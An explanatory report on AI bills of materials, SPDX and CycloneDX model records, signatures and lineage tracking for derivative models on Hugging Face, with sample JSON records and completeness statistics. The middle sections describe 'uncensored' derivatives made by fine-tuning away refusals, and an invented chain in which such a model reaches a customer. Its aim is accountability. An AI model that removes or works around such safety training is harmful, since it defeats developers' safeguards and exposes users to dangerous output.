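# AI bills of materials, model signing and machine-readable provenance for released models

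## Released models, their modified copies and what a record would have to show

Publishers can attach three kinds of record to a model so that others can trace where it came from: an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), a cryptographic signature and a signed attestation. An AI BOM is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software that make up a model or an AI system, along with their licences.

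The demand for such records comes from the way open models spread. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them, alter them and publish the result under another name. The altered model is called a derivative, and whoever made it is a modifier. Nothing in the files stops a modifier from deleting the records that came with the original. Since modifiers can also stay anonymous, it is far from obvious that records can be used to hold anyone to account.

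### What a released model consists of

Developers usually release a model through a hub, a site that hosts models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, where each model has its own repository, a versioned folder of files that belongs to a user account. Besides the weight files, a repository can hold configuration files, tokenizer files, tags, licence information, references to datasets, evaluation results and a model card, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026).

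The weights are long tables of numbers and by far the largest part, often many gigabytes. The configuration file gives the dimensions of the network, which software needs to put each number in its place. The tokenizer splits text into the small units that the network takes as input. Anyone with these files and a suitable computer can run the model without asking the developer for anything.

The model card is a human-readable description of what the model is for, what data went into it, how it scored on tests and where it fails. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a card for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. The model's publisher writes the card, and Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that the format does not enforce any check on it.

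Tags are short structured labels that software can read. A tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" gives the name of the parent model and is the closest thing the hub has to a record of a model's origin. Like the card, it depends on the uploader's declaration.

### How people make derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, usefully defines a derived model as one that takes another model's weights and then goes through further training, quantization or merging. A model that copies only the architecture or code does not count.

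Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. It can shift every weight a little. An adapter is a cheaper variant: the modifier leaves the parent's weights alone and trains a comparatively small set of extra numbers that software adds to them. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) writes the operation as

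W_merged = W_base + ΔW

where W_base stands for the parent's weights and ΔW for the learned change. A modifier can publish ΔW by itself, in which case the download is useless without the parent and the dependence is plain. Or the modifier can do the addition first and publish W_merged, which looks like any other complete model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any training. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding old ones. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests two more complex methods, with the parent models mixed in equal parts and in a ratio of one to three. Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it runs on a home computer. The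 rounding is irreversible and changes almost the whole file.

Modifiers also work on one another's derivatives, creating a family tree. The original pretrained model is the root, and a descendant's lineage is the chain of parents linking it to the root. Laufer and colleagues traced a family descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 through 147 models and five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. A merge has more than one parent, so a family that includes merges is a network rather than a tree.

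Such trees contain only the links that somebody declared. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover lineage from the weights instead, but it has to assume that the collection includes every intermediate model. That assumption fails if a modifier deletes an intermediate model's repository or never published the model.

### The size of the main hub

Erfan and colleagues counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face in their 2026 snapshot. Of these, 100,576 date from 2022, 1,145,805 from 2025 and 632,358 from the part of 2026 that the snapshot covers. The 2022 figure probably includes older models, because the hub dates everything created before 2 March 2022 to that day, as Laufer and colleagues note. By late October 2026, Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models. A snapshot leaves out models that their owners had already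 deleted, so the total ever published there is higher by an unknown amount.

Most of these models are rarely downloaded. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is roughly 44,000 repositories, which is still a lot to document, but good records for them would cover nearly all downloads.

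The harder problem is who publishes the modified copies. According to Hugging Face's spring report (2026), independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. The report describes individuals and small collectives who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), citing the hub's autumn report, states that about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. It also reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

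Some derivatives are made to remove the original developer's safety guardrails, the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for repositories tied to this practice. The search combined 55 keywords with full crawls of 15 known producers, and a language model, GPT-5, sorted the 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164, more than twice as many, were compressed copies. Another 547 were merges, and the rest were datasets. These are counts of repositories, so several may hold the same weights, and a keyword search tends to miss models whose modifiers do not advertise what they did. The search also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default.

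Uncensored copies of models are shared openly. In late October, four of the thirty models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a hobbyists' word for the same thing) in their names. One of them, whose name also included "quantized", was listed with 2.18 million downloads.

### An invented example

The following chain is invented, names included, but each link has many real counterparts.

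A laboratory, Aldermoor, releases Heron, a language model with 8 billion weights. Aldermoor states in the model card that Heron refused 97% of dangerous requests in its tests. An account named quietfox downloads Heron, fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and publishes the result as Heron-Free. Quietfox copies Aldermoor's card, including the test results, and leaves the parent tag empty. A second account, smallbits, quantizes Heron-Free to 4 bits and publishes it as Heron-Free-4bit, with a one-line card and a tag naming Heron-Free as the parent. A travel company, Marlowe, wants a cheap assistant for its website, finds that Heron-Free-4bit runs on hardware it already owns, and deploys it. Weeks later, the assistant gives a customer instructions that Heron would have refused to give. By then, quietfox has deleted the Heron-Free repository.

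### Hashes, signatures and inventories

Marlowe first needs to establish which file it was running. It can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a 16-gigabyte model. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single byte gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Marlowe can therefore compare the hash of its own copy with the one smallbits published to check whether the two files are identical.

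Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. The hashes of Heron and Heron-Free differ as much as those of two unrelated models, so a hash can't help identify a model's parent. The published hash may also be false, because an intruder who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

Public-key signatures protect against the intruder. The signer has a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can check that they match, and an intruder without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who the holder is, whether the model is any good or whether the card is accurate.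 Quietfox could create a key pair in under a second and use it to sign Heron-Free, and the signature would be valid.

The inventory comes from manufacturing, where companies have long kept a bill of materials for each product. According to Safronov and colleagues, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised the same idea for programs in 2018 as the software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM lists a program's components, where they came from and what they depend on. It is most obviously useful when researchers find a security hole in a widely used library, because a company can search its SBOMs for the library instead of checking every product.

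An AI BOM extends the software bill of materials to pretrained models, datasets, training settings and evaluations, usually in one of two open formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. It depends much more than a software BOM does on what its author chose to enter. Tools can often recognise a library inside a finished program from the traces it leaves there, but a file of weights has no comparable labels for the data used to train it.

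The three kinds of record do separate jobs. An inventory lists what went into a model. A signature ties exact bytes to the holder of a key. An attestation is a signed claim about an artifact, for example that a given dataset and program produced these weights.

### Five conditions of accountability

When the customer complains, or a regulator does, somebody will want to know who answers for what happened. For a published model that takes five conditions:

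1. People can identify the artifact, so that everyone involved is talking about the same file.
2. They know its lineage.
3. They can name a responsible party, a person or organisation within reach of a customer, a court or a regulator.
4. The claims that came with the artifact are true, which in practice means that someone is able to check them.
5. Something follows if the claims are false.

In the Heron case, identifying the model is easy if Marlowe kept its copy or at least the hash. The lineage is only partly recorded. The tag on Heron-Free-4bit points to Heron-Free, but that repository no longer exists, and its parent tag was empty when it did. A person might guess the rest from the name, but quietfox could have chosen a different one.

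The 97% refusal rate was true of Heron but became false when quietfox attached it to a model without refusals. This kind of error is easy to overlook because the wording of the claim did not change. An AI BOM that software generated from that card would have included the same number in a machine-readable field. If quietfox had signed the release, the signature would have helped with identification but would not have made the number true.

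This is a reason to be careful with the word "accountability" in technical proposals. Safronov and colleagues propose a scheme in which signed hashes link a finished system back to its weights, code and training data. They write that it provides integrity, traceability and accountability. It does provide integrity and traceability if everyone in the chain takes part, but accountability also requires a party who can be reached and some kind of penalty, and hashes supply neither. The researchers also warn that "trusted", as they use the word, does not mean secure.

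The parties in the chain differ most in the consequences they face. Aldermoor has a name, a reputation to lose and a licence it could try to enforce. Marlowe has customers who can sue it. Quietfox, who made the one change that mattered, could lose an account but can open another the same afternoon.

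## What an AI bill of materials contains in SPDX and CycloneDX

The two usual formats for an AI BOM are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, a project of OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Both began with ordinary software, so a language model's BOM inherits fields designed for code libraries. AI BOMs are often written in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs each value with a label.

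### SPDX: fields for models and datasets

SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, was the first version to cover AI. SPDX (2024) released version 3.0.1 that December. On 26 January 2026, SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of 3.1 for testing and warned that some features may change before the stable release. The 2021 edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, is based on version 2.2.1 and has no AI fields, but ISO has a draft revision that includes them.

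SPDX 3.0.1 groups its fields into nine profiles. The Core profile is required, and authors add others depending on what they want to describe. A model is an "AIPackage" in the AI profile, and a dataset is a "DatasetPackage" in the Dataset profile. Both inherit the fields of the general software package entry.

The AI profile adds fifteen optional fields. Some describe the model's type, domain and application, and whether it acts without human involvement. Others cover training information, hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), data preprocessing and energy use. The rest cover metrics, decision thresholds, explainability, limitations, a safety risk rating, compliance with standards and the use of sensitive personal data.

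The fields SPDX requires are mostly administrative. A model's entry needs an identifier, a name, a version, a primary purpose, a download location, a release time, a supplier, and a note of who created the entry and when. It must also link to the licence the supplier declared and the licence the record's author concluded applies. An entry can meet these requirements without describing the model's training, testing or parent model.

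Hashes are optional too. A record without one gives a download location but doesn't identify the exact file, so if someone replaces the file there, a reader can't detect the change from the record.

The rules on who must be named differ oddly between models and datasets. A model's entry must name its supplier, but the originator is optional. The reverse is true for a dataset. The entry for a derivative model must therefore name whoever distributes it, but not whoever made it. A pseudonym satisfies either requirement.

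The Dataset profile has thirteen fields of its own. Only the data type is mandatory, and it can be set to "noAssertion". The optional fields cover how the data was collected and cleaned, its size in bytes, known noise and bias, anonymisation methods, intended use and confidentiality. Another optional field records how others can get the data, with values such as direct download, registration and "scraping script", which means that users have to reassemble the data themselves because the provider doesn't supply it. Two people who run such a script a year apart may well train on different data.

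Many of these fields hold free text. A program can check that the data collection field is filled in, but it would have to interpret the text to judge the quality of the answer.

### Relationships and a sample record in SPDX

SPDX records connections between elements, such as models and datasets, as separate entries called relationships. Each relationship has a starting element, one or more target elements and a type. The most important types for models are "trainedOn" and "testedOn", which connect a model to its datasets, and "descendantOf", which connects it to its parent. Because every element has its own identifier, relationships in files written by different people can refer to the same model and together form a graph. If researchers find illegal material in a dataset, a company that holds enough of these records can look up every model trained on it, and every descendant of those models,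 without reading model cards.

Suppose quietfox, the pseudonymous modifier in the invented chain, had documented Heron-Free honestly. The core of the SPDX record could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:heron-free",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "name": "Heron-Free",
    "software_packageVersion": "1.0",
    "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
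    "software_downloadLocation": "pkg:huggingface/quietfox/Heron-Free",
    "releaseTime": "2026-06-01T09:00:00Z",
    "suppliedBy": "urn:example:quietfox",
    "ai_informationAboutTraining": "Fine-tuned to remove refusals",
    "ai_metric": [
      { "type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "refusal rate", "value": "0.02" }
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:link-1",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
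    "from": "urn:example:heron-free",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:example:heron"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:link-2",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "from": "urn:example:heron-free",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:no-refusals-data"]
  }
]
```

A complete file would also include entries for quietfox, Heron and the dataset, the record's author and date, and the two licence links. The download location here is a package URL, a short standard address made up of the hosting site, account and repository.

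Quietfox could delete the second entry and change 0.02 to 0.97, and the record would still conform to the specification, because conformity depends only on the record's form. Even specialists can get the form wrong. The minimal example on the website of the SPDX AI Working Group, which wrote the AI profile, omits the supplier, the release time and both licence links, all of which are mandatory.

Comparing a record with other sources can reveal some errors. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a demonstration tool that gathers information about a model from sources such as its source code, user guides, Hugging Face and GitHub, generates AI and dataset BOMs from it, and flags conflicts, for instance over licensing. This should help with careless records, but it would help less with Heron-Free, because quietfox controls both the model card and the record and can make them agree.

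The SPDX 3.1 release candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76, according to Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and Dataset profiles. It also adds profiles for hardware, services, safety, operations and supply chains. The most relevant change for derivative models is a planned way to track fine-tuning lineage and other adaptations.

### How the SPDX group chose its fields

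The format was deliberately made this permissive. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2026) explain the choice at length in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. Theirs is an insiders' account, since several of them helped write the specification.

The working group formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 different participants, although only 20 of them came to more than six. The members drew up a long list of possible fields, compared it with existing kinds of documentation such as model cards, and ended up with 103 candidates. A field got in if it was relevant, if there was a way to represent it and if the group agreed that it was necessary. Twenty fields for models and eighteen for datasets survived, counting some that they share with the rest of SPDX. (The paper gives the total as 36, which doesn't quite match.)

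A year of public consultation began on 8 May 2023. Outsiders proposed 20 changes to the AI parts, and the group accepted 16. Conference audiences gave some of the most useful advice. At a 2023 panel, somebody asked whether software could query the fields for energy use and metrics, which then held free text. The group replaced the text with structured values.

Early drafts required much more information, and practitioners objected because their organisations didn't keep it. Some of it may not be accessible anywhere. Rajbahadur and colleagues note that the sources of even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two foundational image datasets, are not fully disclosed. A complete AI BOM for a self-driving car could also be several gigabytes. The group therefore required only what most projects could supply, and included a single field for any bias the author already knows about.

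This was probably the right choice for a standard that needed users, but it means readers can learn very little about a model from the word "compliant".

The researchers then checked the fields against legal requirements and earlier research. The format could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information that two articles of the EU's AI Act require for registration and testing, but it has no proper relationship for recording the parties involved in a test. The researchers also extracted 46 requirements from eight studies of licensing, open-source risk and supply chains, and matched each one to a place in SPDX. Members of two expert groups broadly approved of this mapping but said they would need more time to check it line by line.

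Between 2022 and mid-2023, the researchers interviewed ten practitioners from outside the working group, without showing them the proposed fields so as not to lead them. Asked about tracing how AI systems come about, one participant from a healthcare software company called it "a general mystery across the industry". A machine learning engineer at a startup said that other work usually took priority over documentation, and that this meant spending a lot of time explaining things in person. A lead data scientist wanted to know a pretrained model's licence, training data, demographics, biases and accuracy, and how its developers had tested it.

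The specification covers everything the ten interviewees asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group postponed until version 3.1. The published list of what they wanted to know about models does not mention the parent model, although lineage is listed under data. The interviews ended in mid-2023, which may have been too early to reflect the problem of strangers republishing one another's models, and ten people is a small sample.

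The last check was a case study at a large multinational software company from June to September 2024. A team there compared the SPDX fields with the company's ethics and legal checklists and found that the fields covered every item. About 60% of the fields in the company's model cards could come directly from an AI BOM. For third-party models, software could fill in 40% of the AI BOM fields by collecting information from websites and hubs.

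That last figure matters to Marlowe, the travel company in the invented chain, because it would have to find the other 60% by hand, by asking modifiers who may not answer. Nearly all of these tests checked whether SPDX has a field for a piece of information, not whether anyone has the information or whether it is true.

### CycloneDX: a model component with a card inside

The standards body Ecma International first ratified CycloneDX in June 2024, publishing version 1.6 as ECMA-424, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released*. The second edition, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), appeared in December 2025 and defines version 1.7. Version 2.0 is planned for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*.

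CycloneDX has supported machine learning models since version 1.5. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, explains how to use this support in version 1.7. An "ML-BOM" is a CycloneDX file whose main subject is a machine learning model.

In CycloneDX, everything in the inventory is a component, and a model's component has the type "machine-learning-model". Only the type and a name are required. The guide recommends much more, starting with a package URL that includes a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of a repository. Adding a file name to the end of the URL identifies a single file. Repositories for quantized models often hold several versions at different precisions, and adding the file name allows each version to have its own entry.

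The manufacturer and the supplier have separate fields. In the guide's example, a record for the language model Qwen-7B, the manufacturer is Alibaba Cloud and the supplier is Hugging Face. By the same convention, the supplier of Heron-Free would be Hugging Face, which did not help make it, and a reader looking for the modifier would have to check "manufacturer" or "publisher".

OWASP CycloneDX recommends including a structured model card in every model's component and forbids one in any other kind of component. The model card has three parts. The first covers the learning approach, task, architecture, datasets, and input and output types. The second contains performance metrics and charts. The third, called "considerations", covers intended users and uses, technical limitations, trade-offs, ethics, fairness and environmental impact.

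The design draws heavily on a Google toolkit for model cards that has since been archived, and OWASP plans to improve it considerably. In the meantime, authors put anything without its own field into a list of properties, which are free-form name-value pairs. OWASP reserves some names so that everyone uses the same ones, including one for the tuning method, with values such as "sft" for supervised fine-tuning and "lora" for a common kind of adapter.

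The guide writes this property as "tune_method" in its example and "tune_methods" in the explanation underneath, while the official OWASP CycloneDX list has "tuning_method". A program that searches for one spelling will miss records that use the others.

In CycloneDX, an author can describe a dataset briefly inside the model card, or give it a full component of type "data" and refer to it from the card. OWASP prefers the component for security and compliance work because it can also record where the dataset came from. The short description suits data that outsiders can't see. In an example from OWASP's guide, a fictional health company fine-tunes a medical model on private patient data. The dataset's address in the record would probably be behind access controls, but a reader without access would still learn that the dataset exists and what the company calls it.

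External references are typed links to material outside the file, such as the repository, the original model card, a research paper or a parent's own ML-BOM. An author can also declare an inventory complete, but this is only the author's claim.

Parents go into a section called "pedigree", as a list of ancestors. Here is Heron-Free again, with the same honest quietfox:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
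  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "heron-free",
      "name": "quietfox/Heron-Free",
      "publisher": "quietfox",
      "version": "9f31c07",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/quietfox/Heron-Free@9f31c07",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
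            "name": "aldermoor/Heron",
            "publisher": "Aldermoor",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/aldermoor/Heron@27be410"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
          "architectureFamily": "transformer",
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "no-refusals-data" } ]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
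          "performanceMetrics": [
            { "type": "refusal rate", "value": "0.02" }
          ]
        },
        "properties": [
          {
            "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method",
            "value": "sft"
          }
        ]
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "no-refusals-data",
      "name": "quietfox/no-refusals"
    }
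  ]
}
```

The commit hash on Heron is useful because repositories change. The guide's example of how to declare a parent uses a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 by the company Unsloth, and it gives the original model's repository without a commit. A reader who follows that link next year may find different weights from the ones Unsloth started with.

As with SPDX, a valid file can contain contradictory values. The guide's example for Qwen-7B gives a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72, far above the score. A format validator would accept this because all three fields contain text, as the format requires.

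### Parents, datasets, adapters and merges

SPDX and CycloneDX record similar information, but they differ in which details have a dedicated field and which have to go into free text.

| | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Optional "descendantOf" relationship | Optional list of ancestors |
| Method of modification | Free text or a hyperparameter entry | Free text or a reserved property |
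| Training and test data | Separate relationship types | One list of datasets for both |
| Dataset details | Thirteen dedicated fields | Short description or a data component |
| Adapter published by itself | Separate package that depends on the parent | Separate component that depends on the parent |
| Quantized copy | Separate package, precision in free text | Separate component, precision in a property |
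| Merge | Several parents, no field for proportions | Several parents, no field for proportions |

SPDX describes data better than CycloneDX. It distinguishes "trainedOn" from "testedOn", so a program can look for datasets listed under both. This check is useful because a model trained on the test questions will score too well on them. In CycloneDX, the author would have to explain each dataset's role in a description.

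CycloneDX's reserved names make it somewhat better than SPDX for recording how a model was modified. SPDX 3.0.1 has a field for the energy used in fine-tuning but none for the fine-tuning method.

Both formats represent merged models poorly. An author can list two parents but has no standard place to record the merging method or the proportions, and a one-to-three mix can behave quite differently from an even one. A bare list of two ancestors is also ambiguous, because the model could be a merge of both, or the second ancestor could be the parent of the first. Authors can avoid this by recording how the ancestors are related, but neither format requires it. OWASP CycloneDX lists fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters among the kinds of change that belong in a pedigree, but not merging.

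An adapter released as a separate file works only with its parent model, whether or not the bill of materials records that dependency. Once the modifier merges the adapter into the parent's weights, the resulting model can run without the parent, and only the optional parent field identifies which model it came from.

The links described so far point from a derivative to its parent, and only the modifier was in a position to write them. Both formats also allow links in the other direction. CycloneDX lets an author list a model's known descendants, and SPDX has the relationship "ancestorOf". Aldermoor could therefore publish a record naming Heron-Free as a descendant of Heron, and quietfox couldn't delete it. This is the only part of either format that doesn't rely on the modifier's goodwill, but Aldermoor would first have to discover Heron-Free and work out where it came from, which is hard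 when a popular model has many thousands of derivatives.

OWASP CycloneDX intends version 2.0 to help readers see who claimed what when parties dispute a record. Each determination in a file would include the technique behind it, the level of confidence, the location of the evidence and the party making it. A file could then include both a supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's, even if they differ.

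### Model cards, datasheets and Croissant

Model cards are for people deciding whether to use a model, and good ones contain explanations and caveats that fit poorly into structured fields. An AI BOM is for software that checks many models for the same specific thing, such as a licence that forbids commercial use. The two overlap, as the 60% in the case study suggests, and CycloneDX puts a structured model card inside the BOM. The structured card is easier to search, but it repeats any errors in the prose it was copied from.

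A datasheet is the equivalent of a model card for a dataset. Gebru and colleagues proposed it as a set of questions, answered in prose, about why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what others should use it for. Several optional fields in the SPDX Dataset profile cover the same topics in a few words each.

Croissant, which Akhtar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is machine-readable like an AI BOM but covers only datasets. It describes a dataset's files and the structure of their records in enough detail for training software to load the data without custom code. An SPDX entry isn't detailed enough for this, since it might give a dataset's size and a sentence about preprocessing, but not what each column means. Croissant has no fields for a model's parent models or the library that runs the model.

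Rajbahadur and colleagues make this last point against model cards, datasheets and Croissant. A model is often a small part of a larger system, and documents that describe only the model miss the rest. Marlowe's assistant consists of Heron-Free-4bit, a program to run it, a web server and dozens of libraries. A description of the training data doesn't help when somebody finds a security hole in the program that loads the weights. A bill of materials can list all these parts in one inventory. The SPDX group hopes to connect its records to Croissant files rather than replace them, which seems sensible, since few people will describe the same dataset twice.

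### Two standards for one job

One complaint about having two formats for the same purpose is that toolmakers have to support both or choose one. Buyers may receive half their records in each format, and a company that wants to trace a family of models then has to combine the two sets.

The split between SPDX and CycloneDX looks likely to last, because US federal cybersecurity guidance refers to both formats and each has its own standards body. Rajbahadur and colleagues call CycloneDX a credible alternative but think it fails to capture the full complexity of a model's life cycle. There are signs of contact between the two projects, since Bennet lists feedback from OWASP among the inputs to the second release candidate of SPDX 3.1.

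Converters are the practical way to move between SPDX and CycloneDX. OWASP's command-line tool can convert one format to the other. Protobom, a software library under the Open Source Security Foundation, reads a file in either format into a neutral internal form and writes it out in the other. This works reasonably well for ordinary software because both formats record names, versions, suppliers, hashes and dependencies.

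Models are harder to convert. SPDX only gained AI fields in version 3.0, so a converter that writes the older version 2 has nowhere to put a model card or a list of training data, except perhaps a comment. Even the current formats match only loosely. In the CycloneDX record for Heron-Free, the ancestor easily becomes a "descendantOf" relationship, but the dataset has to become either "trainedOn" or "testedOn", and the file doesn't indicate which. The tuning method becomes free text. SPDX also requires a release time and two licence links that the CycloneDX record lacks, so the converter must either insert placeholders or leave them out and produce an invalid file.

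In the other direction, the thirteen dataset fields become a description and some properties whose names can vary between converters. A record converted to the other format and back can therefore lose details that its author entered, and the recipient can't tell whether the author or the software caused a gap.

The loss inconveniences people who keep good records. It makes little difference to the Heron case, because quietfox could leave out the parent in both formats and could have done the same under a single standard with the same optional field.

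## How complete and accurate published model records are

SPDX and CycloneDX let authors leave most fields empty, so the value of an AI BOM depends on what people enter. Researchers have measured this on Hugging Face several times, mostly by counting filled fields. These counts don't measure whether an entry is informative or whether it is accurate.

An entry in a model's record can be present but uninformative or false. For Heron-Free, the invented model from which quietfox removed the refusals, the description "a language model that generates text" would be true but useless to Marlowe, the travel company. The 97% refusal rate that quietfox copied from the original card is informative but false. Checking whether an entry is true requires evidence from outside the record.

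### How the OWASP generator builds and scores a record

In the largest study, Erfan and colleagues generated the AI BOMs themselves rather than collecting ones that publishers had written. They used the OWASP AIBOM Generator, an open-source program that takes the name of a Hugging Face model and compiles the repository's metadata, model card, configuration and licence details into a CycloneDX file. The results show roughly what a company could find out automatically about a model it wants to use.

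The researchers took a snapshot of 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about one in thirty, because processing everything would have taken too many resources and rarely downloaded models give little evidence of reuse. The sample is probably better documented than the rest of the hub. Datasets appear in 39.35% of the generated records, whereas Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that only 7.1% of all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025 had any datasets declared in their metadata.

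The generator gives each record a completeness score out of 100, which OWASP presents as a measure of how well the model is documented. The fields fall into five categories, and the score for category i is

S_i = (fields present ÷ total fields) × W_i

where W_i is the category's weight. The generator adds up the five scores and then applies penalties. A record loses 10% if two or three fields that the tool classes as critical are missing, and 20% if four or more are. It loses another 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

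Erfan and colleagues report the lowest share of filled fields in each category, so one can calculate the score of a repository that has the lowest share in every category.

| Category | Weight | Lowest share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 6% | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
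| Subtotal | 100 | | 49.1 |

If only the 5% penalty applies, the final score is 49.1 × 0.95 = 46.6, which is the lowest score in the study. The mean was 54.31, the median 54.10 and the highest 68.70.

The mean score of 54 overstates how well the models are documented. The shares in the table are minimums, so every model in the sample received at least 49.1 points before penalties, and the average final score is less than 8 points above the lowest. All 20 points for required fields come from the format's name and version, the record's serial number and the record's version, all of which the generator can fill in without the publisher's help.

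Under these weights, adding a link to a research paper raises the score more than adding a safety-risk assessment, because four external references share 10 points while more than a dozen model-card fields share 30. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists stronger scoring and better extraction among the project's plans.

### What the generated records contained

The results for individual fields are more informative than the total.

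| Field | Share of 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
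| Performance metrics | 0% |

The two rows for descriptions show that nearly every record had a description, but only 211 had one that was more than placeholder text.

Models documented in one respect tend to be documented in others. Among models with both a linked paper and declared datasets, 49.04% of the records included technical limitations, compared with 7.16% among models with neither. A buyer who wants a quick first filter could reasonably check for a linked paper.

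The highest score does not reliably show who wrote a model's documentation. Of the 97,940 models, 269 reached 68.70, and Erfan and colleagues note that redistributed or quantized versions of well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen dominate this group. The people who published those copies may have written excellent documentation, but copying the original developer's card would have scored just as well. Heron-Free, with its copied card, would earn the same model-card points as Heron.

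### Fields that were always empty

Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations, training information and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 records. Erfan and colleagues treat the empty fields mainly as gaps in documentation, but it seems very unlikely that no publisher of a popular model had written anything on these subjects.

There is direct evidence that some models had published performance metrics. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a structured format for test results and includes example entries from two well-known models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share of Hugging Face models that report accuracy at just under 15%. At that rate, a sample of this size would include thousands of such models. Most likely, the generator did not find the results or did not put them in the field that the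 researchers counted.

The 0.22% figure for meaningful descriptions needs the same caution, because the median card length that Laufer and colleagues measured indicates that many publishers wrote more than a placeholder, even if some of it was boilerplate.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 records by hand, but compared their extracted scores with the generator's own reports, not with the original model cards. This check could catch copying errors in their data, but not information the generator had missed, such as a paragraph on intended use.

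Only publishers can supply information they never wrote down, but a better generator could recover information that the software overlooked in their text. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) tested another generator on 312 Hugging Face models and found both incomplete metadata and model cards with no common layout.

### Whether the contents are accurate

A completeness score cannot reveal errors, so someone has to check whether the contents are correct. *AIGen* (2026) does this on a small scale for a generator of the same name, which works inside a machine learning project and can read the data recorded there by MLflow, a program for logging training runs. The test covered eight open-source projects, including one that analyses X-rays and one that predicts air quality.

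AIGen produced 124 fields. The developers rated 59% of them free of errors and another 32% good, with minor omissions. The other 9% lacked substantial information or contained factual errors. Hyperparameters and metrics received the best ratings, since the tool could copy them from a log.

These results are encouraging, but the developers evaluated their own tool, and they first had to add MLflow to each project's training scripts, which requires the cooperation of whoever trains the model. Marlowe has only the published files, so it couldn't use this method on Heron-Free-4bit.

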